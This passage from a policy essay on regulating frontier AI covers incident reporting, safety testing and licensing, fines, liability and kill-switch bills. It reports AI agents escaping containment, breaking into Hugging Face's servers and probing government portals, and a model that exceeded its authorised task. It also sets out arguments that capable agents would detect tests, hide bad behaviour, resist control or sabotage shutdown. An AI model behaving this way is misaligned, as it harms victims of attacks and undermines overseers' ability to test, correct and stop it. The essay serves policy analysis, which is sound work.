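The deadlines in all three texts limit only the time from discovering an incident to reporting it. A case involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, shows how much the time before discovery can matter. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites that summer. In the Medicare case, they accessed a portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

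The table shows when each report would have been due if OpenAI had learned of the access on the earliest or latest possible day in August. These dates apply only if the access was reportable, which is doubtful under California's definition.

| Deadline from discovery | Report due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Report due if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August, 45 days after the access | 1 September, 75 days after |
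| 72 hours | 4 August, 47 days after | 3 September, 77 days after |
| 5 days | 6 August, 49 days after | 5 September, 79 days after |
| 15 days | 16 August, 59 days after | 15 September, 89 days after |

At least 44 days, and perhaps as many as 74, passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, so even an instant report would have reached the government more than six weeks late. Cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours would have saved two weeks. If OpenAI found out on the later date, the notice of 10 September would have met the 15-day deadline with five days to spare.

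Other incidents took longer to become public. In September, Reuters reported a previously undisclosed case from May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to Mission Local. When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and Meta did so soon afterwards. The other developers may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to disclose them, and a reporting deadline addresses only the last of these possibilities.

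A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives companies a reason not to look, as does a trigger based on a model's dangerous properties. One remedy is to start the deadline when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident. A court would then need some idea of what careful monitoring involves, and the company would need to have kept the records.

According to a recital in the European code, relevant information is often scattered, and some may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident. Companies should therefore document it before anything goes wrong. The code also calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the company chooses in advance. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training, which would serve the same purpose. An expert told Fortune that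 the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors, but a monitoring requirement could help developers discover problems sooner whatever OpenAI's motive.

Victims may also notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. California accepts confidential incident reports from the public through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A victim could use it to warn the state that an attack looked like the work of an AI agent, and officials could ask the few frontier developers whether the agent was theirs. But the law requires Cal OES to review only the reports that developers submit. Reviewing reports from the public is optional, and developers don't have to answer the office's questions.

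## Safety testing and licensing

A developer can disclose only what it knows, and it learns about a new model mainly by testing it. If the tests are poor, even an honest company may publish a reassuring report about a dangerous system. The third premise of the argument against narrow regulation is that such rules do not give the authorities true information. Whether that premise holds depends partly on how well tests work on advanced AI.

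The harm a poor test does also depends on the law. Under a disclosure rule, a developer can go ahead with the system despite a poor test, whereas under licensing the developer first needs approval from a public authority, which can refuse because of a poor test. Licensing is the opposite of a narrow rule, but comparing it with disclosure shows how much of the problem comes from the tests and how much from the law.

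### The argument that some agents cannot be tested

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that safety tests will fail for a class of systems they call long-term planning agents. These are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal best over a long period.

1. An agent that plans far ahead much better than people do has a reason to stop them from interfering with its goal, if it gets the chance.
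2. It also has a reason to behave well in any test it recognises, because developers only deploy agents that pass.
3. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, because the agent might succeed.
4. A test that only simulates this chance is uninformative if the agent sees through it.
5. So nobody can establish by testing that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind is safe, and the law should not permit developers to build one.

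The first premise might hold in reinforcement learning, for example, because operators can withhold the reward that the agent has learned to maximise. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen argued that very advanced agents will be good at maximising reward, and that maximising it fully means removing anything that could interrupt it.

Cohen said that tricking agents into revealing themselves might work on the most advanced systems for years and fill hundreds of papers. If the fourth premise holds, all that evidence would be irrelevant to the first agent able to recognise the trick.

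### Whether capable agents would resist control

In earlier work with two colleagues, Cohen derived the incentive to resist from several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must consider it possible that tampering with its reward would count as success, be able to test this with little downside, and have some way to take over. Cohen concedes that the assumption about tampering is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences. If training produces models that resemble people in this respect, the incentive is weaker.

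Language models are a borderline case. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners that owed most of their ability to imitating human text. He thinks a pure imitator would be fairly safe, because its actions would be no more effective than those of the people it copies. This argument for the safety of chatbots has become somewhat weaker since then, as developers have devoted more of the models' training to reinforcement learning.

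Developers could also design systems without the incentive. Cohen once proposed an agent that maximizes only the reward it receives in a single session with one person in a sealed room. The session ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect its reward. He admits this would be inconvenient for business. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests building systems that are superhuman in one field but have little knowledge of hacking or persuasion, though it warns that several such systems with complementary skills might collude.

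A law would have to distinguish dangerous designs from safe ones. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one participant defended this distinction as a matter of degree, arguing that a dangerous agent becomes more likely as developers reward outcomes more directly, measure them over longer periods and connect the system more closely to the world. This is scientifically plausible, but it is hard to turn a sliding scale into a law that permits some designs and bans others.

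### Whether a safe test can be realistic

The Hugging Face attack supports a modest form of the third premise, since it grew out of a test of hacking ability. But the agents escaped because OpenAI had isolated them badly. Better isolation might make realistic hacking tests safe for some time, even if it would not contain an agent far more capable than its developers.

Premise 4 requires the agent to recognise tests reliably. An agent that is unsure whether a situation is real or simulated has to behave well either way, which is what its developer wants. But the agent can wait for an opportunity that would be hard to fake convincingly, such as simultaneous control of thousands of real computers.

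Developers can also examine a model's internal computations. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) list this as one of several methods that could supplement behavioural tests. They note that researchers have often applied it to small models, but that it was still an open question whether it yields useful findings about large ones.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a mathematical reason, which doesn't depend on deception, to doubt that testing can verify an agent's safety. It models an agent as a language model that repeatedly has a computer run programs. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires predicting whether the first program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do that for every program.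 If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the answer can always be computed, but doing so can take an impractical amount of work. Agents that are safe separately can also be unsafe together.

This result shows that no checker can be right about every possible agent. A regulator needs to judge only a few actual agents, can refuse those that are too complicated to judge, and can accept a small risk of error. The proof therefore rules out a legal requirement of certainty, but not a requirement that developers build systems whose safety others can check.

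Cohen's proposed prohibition would also stop some harmless agents. He accepts this because nobody can yet identify exactly which agents are dangerous, and he would relax the prohibition as the science improves. Critics can reply that an agent nobody can certify by testing might still be safe with good enough safeguards.

### Test results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained versions of the models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

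Training might have made the models less inclined to act covertly, or it might have made them better at noticing tests. OpenAI acknowledges that the second effect may have distorted the results, and that rare but serious failures remained. Apollo Research points out that the bad behaviour disappears in both cases, so researchers need to know why. They could find out partly by reading the models' written reasoning. A regulator is better off than Cohen's argument assumes as long as models reason in text that people can read and trust.

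Tests of ability have a different problem, which is that they become too easy for good models. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March had already cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. A law with a 40-hour limit would therefore lack a reliable test, and OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on this kind of ability.

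OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026 but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised task. Reuters reported this in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Tests can therefore still catch bad behaviour in one of the most capable models yet built, and a company can act on the result without a regulator's order. The case does not show how many unsafe models pass, because a model that successfully deceives its testers would not fail the test. It is also compatible with Cohen's argument, which concerns agents capable enough to see why they should hide bad behaviour.

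### What a passed test is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often unsafe systems pass too. Call a system unsafe if it would cause serious harm unless something stopped it. Suppose that officials think a new system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and that safe systems pass the test 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains after a pass:

risk after a pass = (0.20 × *q*) / (0.20 × *q* + 0.80 × 0.95)

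Here *q* is the share of unsafe systems that pass. If the test is good and *q* is 10%, the risk that a system that passes is unsafe falls from 20% to 0.02/0.78, or 2.6%. If unsafe systems usually recognise the test and *q* is 90%, the risk is 0.18/0.94, or 19%. The developer can truthfully announce in both cases that its model passed, but in the second case passing is almost no evidence that the model is safe.

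If unsafe systems always pass, the risk after a pass is 21%, slightly higher than before the test. This could happen if a deceptive agent took more care under test than an honest but clumsy one.

Repeating the weak test adds little, because an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones. Even if each result were independent, it would take 29 passes in a row to bring the risk below 5%. Officials would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal computations.

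### The burden of proof

The table compares three rules in a hypothetical case where developers submit 100 such systems, 20 of them unsafe. The first is a disclosure rule. The second lets officials stop a system only if they show that its risk exceeds 50%. The third requires the developer to show that the risk is below 5%.

| Rule | Good test (10% of unsafe systems pass) | Weak test (90% of unsafe systems pass) |
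|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | All 100 may proceed, 20 of them unsafe | All 100 may proceed, 20 of them unsafe |
| Officials must show risk above 50% | 78 proceed, 2 of them unsafe | All 100 proceed, 20 of them unsafe |
| Developer must show risk below 5% | 78 proceed, 2 of them unsafe | None proceeds, and 80 safe systems are lost |

With the good test, the last two rules give the same result. The systems that fail are 18 unsafe ones and 4 safe ones, so a failing system has an 82% chance of being unsafe, and officials can stop it. With the weak test, only 2 unsafe systems and 4 safe ones fail, so a failing system has just a 33% chance of being unsafe. That is too low for officials to stop any system if they bear the burden of proof. If developers bear it, they cannot get approval even for a system that passes, because it still has a 19% chance of being unsafe.

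If tests are poor, the middle rule is as permissive as a disclosure rule, and the strictest rule is in effect a ban. At a starting risk of 20%, the developer can satisfy the strictest rule only with a test that catches more than 80% of unsafe systems. This requirement gives companies a reason to invest in better tests, which a disclosure rule does not.

The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the starting risk. If officials began at 5% instead of 20%, even a pass on the weak test would bring the risk just under the limit, to 4.7%. Developers would argue for a low starting figure and critics for a high one, and no experiment could settle the dispute for a kind of system that nobody has built. A legislature that shifts the burden of proof therefore also has to decide who sets the starting figure.

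*Taking control* (2023) proposes putting the burden on companies before they run critical experiments, as other high-risk industries do. Carpenter and Ezell caution that people can imagine a horrific outcome for almost any powerful technology, and they do not think this alone justifies the most restrictive response. If 20 of 100 systems were unsafe, refusing all of them would prevent up to 20 disasters but lose the benefits of the 80 safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how large the disasters would be.

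### Drug approval as a model

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, which recounts his request, calls licensing insufficient by itself, especially if it covers only efforts of that scale. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth advocacy group Encode Justice supported a federal licensing system with several tiers, similar to one that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

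Supporters of licensing often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell define its method as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The company must run trials, and the agency uses the results to decide whether the drug may be sold. The two powers strengthen each other. The agency usually demands more evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company tests more. The company also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because its future profits depend on getting its next drugs approved. AI companies would probably feel similar pressure, because they release new models often.

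The difference between the two powers shows after approval, when the agency has less leverage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

Drug approval relies on conditions that advanced AI only partly meets. Officials would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product, which is seldom a problem with a drug. Doctors also know most of what can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often it happens. AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. Tests may miss such harms, just as banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

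An unapproved drug on a shelf is fairly harmless, but an unreleased model can attack other computers, or a thief can copy it. A licence that covered only public release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. A licence for training would apply early enough, but officials would have no finished model to test, so they would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models. Under the 5% rule, officials who started with a risk estimate of 20% would have to refuse the licence unless this evidence was strong.

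Carpenter and Ezell think licensing may still be possible despite these difficulties. They expect better tests and experience with milder rules to solve some of them.

American law also constrains testing and licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. An agency would need clear legal authority to issue licences, and the government would have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model that officials cannot take away without a fair procedure.

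### How an applicant could game a licence

An AI company can also game the tests. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can design a licence that attracts every compliant company and no others. In their design, a company pays a fee to enter the market, and its test results determine how much it may charge for its service. A company with a bad model expects to earn less than the fee, so it stays out of the market.

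They prove that this works perfectly only if no mixture of failing models can pass (the set of failing results must also be closed, a technical condition). Suppose the law requires more than 80% accuracy for each of two groups of people. One model scores 95% for the first group and 70% for the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that chooses between them at random for each case scores 82.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model. A checklist of separate requirements usually allows this trick. The proof also covers only results that a regulator can observe, so the design offers no protection against an agent that behaves differently outside the test.

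### The objections of Kapoor and Narayanan

Kapoor and Narayanan, who prefer rules on uses and better defences, argued against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023). They argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so governments would have to monitor data centres for unlicensed training. As training became cheaper, the monitoring would have to become more intrusive and international. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and they estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. They thought licensing might delay the spread of a given ability by a few years at most.

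By 2026 they thought the delay would be even shorter. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months. They see no bottleneck for AI equivalent to the enriched uranium needed for bombs, which makes nuclear controls work to some extent. They also ask supporters of licensing how far they would go, and whether they would restrict open models or the movement of researchers between countries.

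This is a strong objection to licensing as a way to prevent anyone from getting a known ability, but a weaker one to licensing as a check on the first system of its kind, which probably comes from one of a few identifiable companies with very large data centres. Carpenter and Ezell note that the owners of those data centres could detect big training runs. Even a short delay can be valuable if people use it well. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that good evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider voluntary evaluations a fairly mild intervention.

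Their second complaint is that licensing would concentrate the industry. If thousands of products use one company's model, a single security flaw affects them all, and a job applicant whom the model rates poorly may be rejected everywhere. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could enforce licensing, since a law that fails to keep competitors out does not create a monopoly. Both can be partly true if small law-abiding companies stop developing AI while criminals and foreign laboratories continue.

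### Expertise and capture

A licensing authority would need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than banks, so an AI authority could be much smaller. The drafters of the European code recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, but even that many would be hard to recruit given the salaries developers pay.

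An authority that lacks its own experts has to rely on the companies' experts, tests and vocabulary. Kapoor and Narayanan regard the 2023 lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Licensed companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology. *The AI Regulator's Toolbox* warns that licensing may make regulators overconfident, and that companies may use their licensed status to promote harmful products that the licence does not cover, as some financial firms have done.

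A single powerful AI agency could also clash with existing ones. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* predicts overlapping and conflicting jurisdictions, because many agencies already regulate some use of AI. Licensing only the largest training runs would reduce this problem, since no existing agency supervises them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The developer writes it and the authority looks for flaws in it. Unlike a fixed test, it can combine several kinds of evidence, and the developer must explain why passing a test should count as evidence of safety.

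Safety testing can also focus on the safeguards around a model rather than the model itself. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes evaluations that check whether countermeasures, such as a second model that monitors the first, are enough to prevent harm. In the earlier example, the system had a 19% risk after a weak test. If the developer can show that its safeguards would stop an unsafe system 80% of the time, the risk of serious harm falls to about 3.8%, which meets the 5% limit.

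This partly avoids the testing dilemma, because human experts can attack the safeguards themselves and have no reason to hold back. However, a more capable agent might find a way through that the experts missed, much as OpenAI's agents got past the company's attempts to isolate them.

Authorities also need a way to check each claim in the argument. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined the technical requirements in two sets of government purchasing rules, one Canadian and one from the World Economic Forum. They found that experts can already set an alarm for a chosen measurement, such as a model's error rate, but cannot yet monitor many measurements at once without missing problems or raising too many false alarms. Certifying the settings in which a system will work well also needs more research. A safety case for an advanced agent would depend on claims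 that require these harder checks. An authority that accepted such claims without being able to check them would be no better informed than readers of a company's published framework.

### The audits in Illinois

Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028, which are a weaker form of checking. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately, which journalists and customers cannot do. Stanford HAI favours outside audits under government oversight because they let officials verify companies' claims without hiring a large staff. The oversight matters because an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

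Auditing compliance does not improve the test itself. If 90% of unsafe systems pass, even a perfect audit only confirms that the company honestly reported a result that leaves a 19% risk. Annual audits can also come too late. The Hugging Face episode ran from May to July, so it could have started and ended between two audits.

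## Penalties, liability and the power to stop a system

An auditor's finding or a failed test reduces the danger only if the developer then changes what it does. A law can make bad conduct expensive enough that the company chooses to change, or it can let an official order the company to stop. Critics of narrow regulation say that existing rules don't require anyone to act on the information they reveal, and that the penalties are too weak to deter bad conduct.

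### When a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money breaks a rule when it gains more than it expects to lose. A fine therefore deters such a company when:

probability of having to pay × fine > gain from breaking the rule

Take a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in yearly turnover, or about $137 million a day.

| Amount | In dollars | Share of yearly turnover | Time the developer needs to take it in sales |
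|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| Maximum EU fine for the provider of a general-purpose model | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| One month's revenue, for comparison | $4.2 billion | 8.3% | One month |

Suppose the developer can release a new model a month early by skipping a safety test that the law requires. If the new model adds 10% to monthly sales of $4.2 billion and half of the addition is profit, releasing it early is worth about $210 million. This is far less than the month's total sales because the older models would have kept selling and the company has to pay for chips, electricity and staff. The European fine deters the early release if the company thinks it has more than a 14% chance of paying the maximum. Even if punishment is certain, the Californian fine deters it only if a court finds more than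 200 separate violations.

Fines deter companies least in a race to build AGI, because winning could be worth an enormous amount. If breaking a rule raised a company's chance of winning a $1 trillion market by one percentage point, the violation would be worth $10 billion, more than six times the maximum European fine. Legislators could raise fines, but only very large ones would change that calculation.

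Companies have other reasons to obey. A developer could lose customers and staff if a court found that it had lied about safety, and many executives follow the law without working out the odds of being penalized. An order to withdraw a model can also cost far more than a fine. If one model brings in a fifth of the developer's revenue, withdrawing it costs about $27 million a day in lost sales, which exceeds the maximum fine in California in under an hour and the European maximum in about eight weeks.

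### Liability for harm

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, so the bill grows with the harm, and legislators don't have to predict which precautions will matter. But nobody can collect more than the company has:

company's expected cost = probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its conduct creates a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $100 million because it can't pay more than it has. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore lose the company money, even though it would be worth five times its price to society. If the disaster destroyed the courts or killed everyone, nobody could sue, and the company's expected liability would be zero.

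Compulsory insurance would partly fix this problem. If the developer had to buy $200 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the company's expected cost would rise to $300 million, and the $200 million precaution would become worth buying. The company would also have to pay premiums before any disaster, and an insurer could demand inspections. However, no insurer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster in full, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base premiums on.

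The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the company's expected cost is $900 million less than the expected harm. Suppose the same conduct also has a 5% chance of causing a minor accident. If a court added $18 billion to the damages after each minor accident, the company's expected cost would rise by 5% of $18 billion, which is the missing $900 million.

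The court would need to estimate how likely the disaster was, and a jury that put the chance at 0.01% instead of 0.1% would award a tenth as much. American courts would also have to accept a very large award for a small injury. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the minor accident did $10 million of damage, an $18 billion award would be 1,800 times the compensation.

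Weil's proposal also depends on minor accidents happening first. The Hugging Face breach would be a natural test case, since the agents took a limited amount of data but revealed failures that could have led to something worse. But courts might never get such a case from a system that hid its aims until it could do great harm.

### Whether law can deter an AI system

Salib and Goldstein argue that punishment adds nothing for an AGI that already expects to be switched off. This is a sound objection to threatening the system, but the laws discussed so far penalize its developer. A fine can give the developer a reason to control a system that can't itself be deterred, much as liability gives the owner of a dangerous dog a reason to build a fence. But the developer may not know how to control the system. If nobody can reliably find and remove a hidden goal, a company facing a heavy penalty can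 only abandon the system or continue and hope for the best, and a $1 trillion prize is a strong reason to continue.

A legislature could instead require developers to design systems that obey the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this idea. Such a system would follow the rules that would apply to a person in its position, even if those rules don't legally apply to software. For example, it would refuse to make fraudulent claims when marketing a product. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and amend the law to impose duties on AI systems themselves. The approach doesn't depend on the system fearing punishment, because the developer would train it to treat illegality as a reason to refuse.

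This would address some of the conduct seen in 2026. Deliberately breaking into another company's servers is a crime when a person does it, so an agent that obeyed the law would have stayed out of Hugging Face's servers. The rules would also come from public institutions, whereas developers now write most of the principles that guide their models.

The main objection is that training a system to obey the law requires control over its behaviour that developers lack. A system that recognises tests could learn to obey the law only when it expects someone to check. Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" for safe behaviour and say it cannot replace regulation of companies.

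Obedience to the law is also hard to define for an AI agent. Many crimes depend on what the offender intended, and lawyers have no settled way to apply that idea to a model. An agent may have a user in Texas, run on a server in Ireland and affect someone in Japan, so its designers must decide whose law it follows. Even an agent that obeys the law could do serious harm through acts that no legislature has thought to forbid.

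Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs legal interests through rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A system with these rights would have something to lose. Suppose a system values complete control at 100, a lasting trading relationship with people at 60 and being switched off at 0. Without rights, it expects to be switched off even if it behaves, so an attack with any chance of success looks better than behaving. With rights, behaving is worth 60, and the system attacks only if it thinks the attack has more than a 60% chance of success.

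The same illustrative numbers show the weakness of legal rights as a restraint. A more capable system would be more likely to win a conflict with people, and it could use its property to buy computing power that improved its chances further. It would also gain less from trade as people's work became less useful to it. Legal rights would therefore restrain a system that would probably lose a conflict much better than one that would probably win. They would not restrain a system whose goals trade cannot serve.

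### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government has already forced a frontier model off the market without an AI statute. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off every customer within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

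The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them too, and applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases.

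Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) recounts that on 26 June the government let more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls four days later, although Mythos 5 remained restricted for organisations outside the US. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. If the hypothetical developer lost a fifth of its sales for 18 days, its revenue would fall by about $490 million, nearly 500 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The order also worked within hours, whereas a fine usually follows a long investigation.

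The order's legal basis was shaky. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, but it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never see the model's weights or source code, and that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, but the rules on releases inside the US exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

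A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis, but customers never receive the weights, so it would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees might have been needed to fix the flaw.

For AGI, the larger gap is that the order restricted only who could use the models. Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using them in-house, including to build more capable ones, so a system that was dangerous to its own developer could have kept running.

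The government also gave Anthropic no general standard to meet. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. The lack of a standard also weakens deterrence, because a company that cannot tell what will trigger an order has little reason to change its behaviour in advance. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair statutory process.

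### The European power to restrict a model

The EU has such a process in Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Officials therefore don't have to present a domestic safety problem as an export issue, and they can act against both European and foreign companies.

Losing access to the European market is a substantial threat to a company that sells there. If European customers supply a fifth of the hypothetical developer's revenue, losing them for a year would cost it $10 billion in sales, almost seven times the maximum fine. But an American developer could still sell the model in the United States and use it in its own laboratory, and it might accept the loss if it expected the model to transform its research.

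### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to give the US government direct power to stop AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after a "covered incident".

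The company would operate the switch, and officials would check afterwards that it had complied. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Officials could act before anyone died, because a covered incident includes a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, interfering with an instruction to shut down or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage.

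The bill would probably not have covered the attack that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began in a test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes structured testing. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being "red-teaming", or testing by simulated attack, once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define.

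The revenue condition could create another gap. A company is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court applied this to each model separately, a model released in 2026 would have no 2025 revenue, so the bill would exempt it in its first year. If the court treated a whole product such as ChatGPT as the technology, the gap would mostly disappear. The department would have to update these definitions every year, so it could settle the question without a new statute.

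Defying an emergency order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day in fines. The hypothetical developer would lose $27 million a day in sales by withdrawing the model, so the fine alone might be too low to make it comply, although its lost profit would be smaller than its lost sales. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, and executives who ignored a judge's order would risk punishment for contempt.

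Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill could create a "false baseline of safety". He thinks companies would meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. Any minimum standard carries that risk, and the objection is weaker here because even a company with excellent safety practices needs a way to turn its model off. Thierer also doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough, and that objection is harder to answer. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, has also called a kill switch "not enough" and urged constant automated monitoring, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

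The Hugging Face case supports Gates. A switch would have been useful between May and July only if someone with authority over it had known what the agents were doing. The system must also be unable to tamper with the switch. If a model has already sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, an order to use it achieves nothing, and the company would have to cut the power to the machines or disconnect them.

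Senator John Kennedy prefers to leave the decision to companies. The Senate blocked his AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026, when he asked to advance it by unanimous consent (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Leaving companies in charge reduces the risk of political abuse, but it does little to help when a developer sees the danger and continues for commercial reasons. Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models before release (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In late November, Lieu's bill was still in committee.

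### What officials could stop after a model spreads

All three powers work by giving an order to a company. They are strongest while one developer keeps the only copy of the weights on servers it controls. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals and distributes them, the company receiving the order no longer controls most of the copies.

| Power | One copy, on the developer's servers | Many copies, held by many people |
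|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Can cut off foreign users, and in June cut off everyone | Can punish some known exporters, but cannot recover copies; the rules exempt widely published software |
| EU market powers | Can remove the model from the European market | Can stop companies from offering it in Europe, but not people from running private copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act, as proposed | Can make a covered company shut the model down | Can shut down the covered company's service, but not copies run by others |

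Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can practically contain their spread worldwide. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint in June, even though the government was controlling access to software, but a published model has none. If 10,000 people hold copies and officials find and delete 99% of them, the remaining 100 holders can each make more.

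How much those copies matter depends on the danger. One copy may be enough for someone who wants instructions for a weapon. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents needs much more computing power, and a very large model runs slowly without specialised chips. If officials could get the biggest cloud companies to stop running the model, they might prevent many large attacks, even though private copies would survive.

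## Whether bans and compute caps escape the same objections

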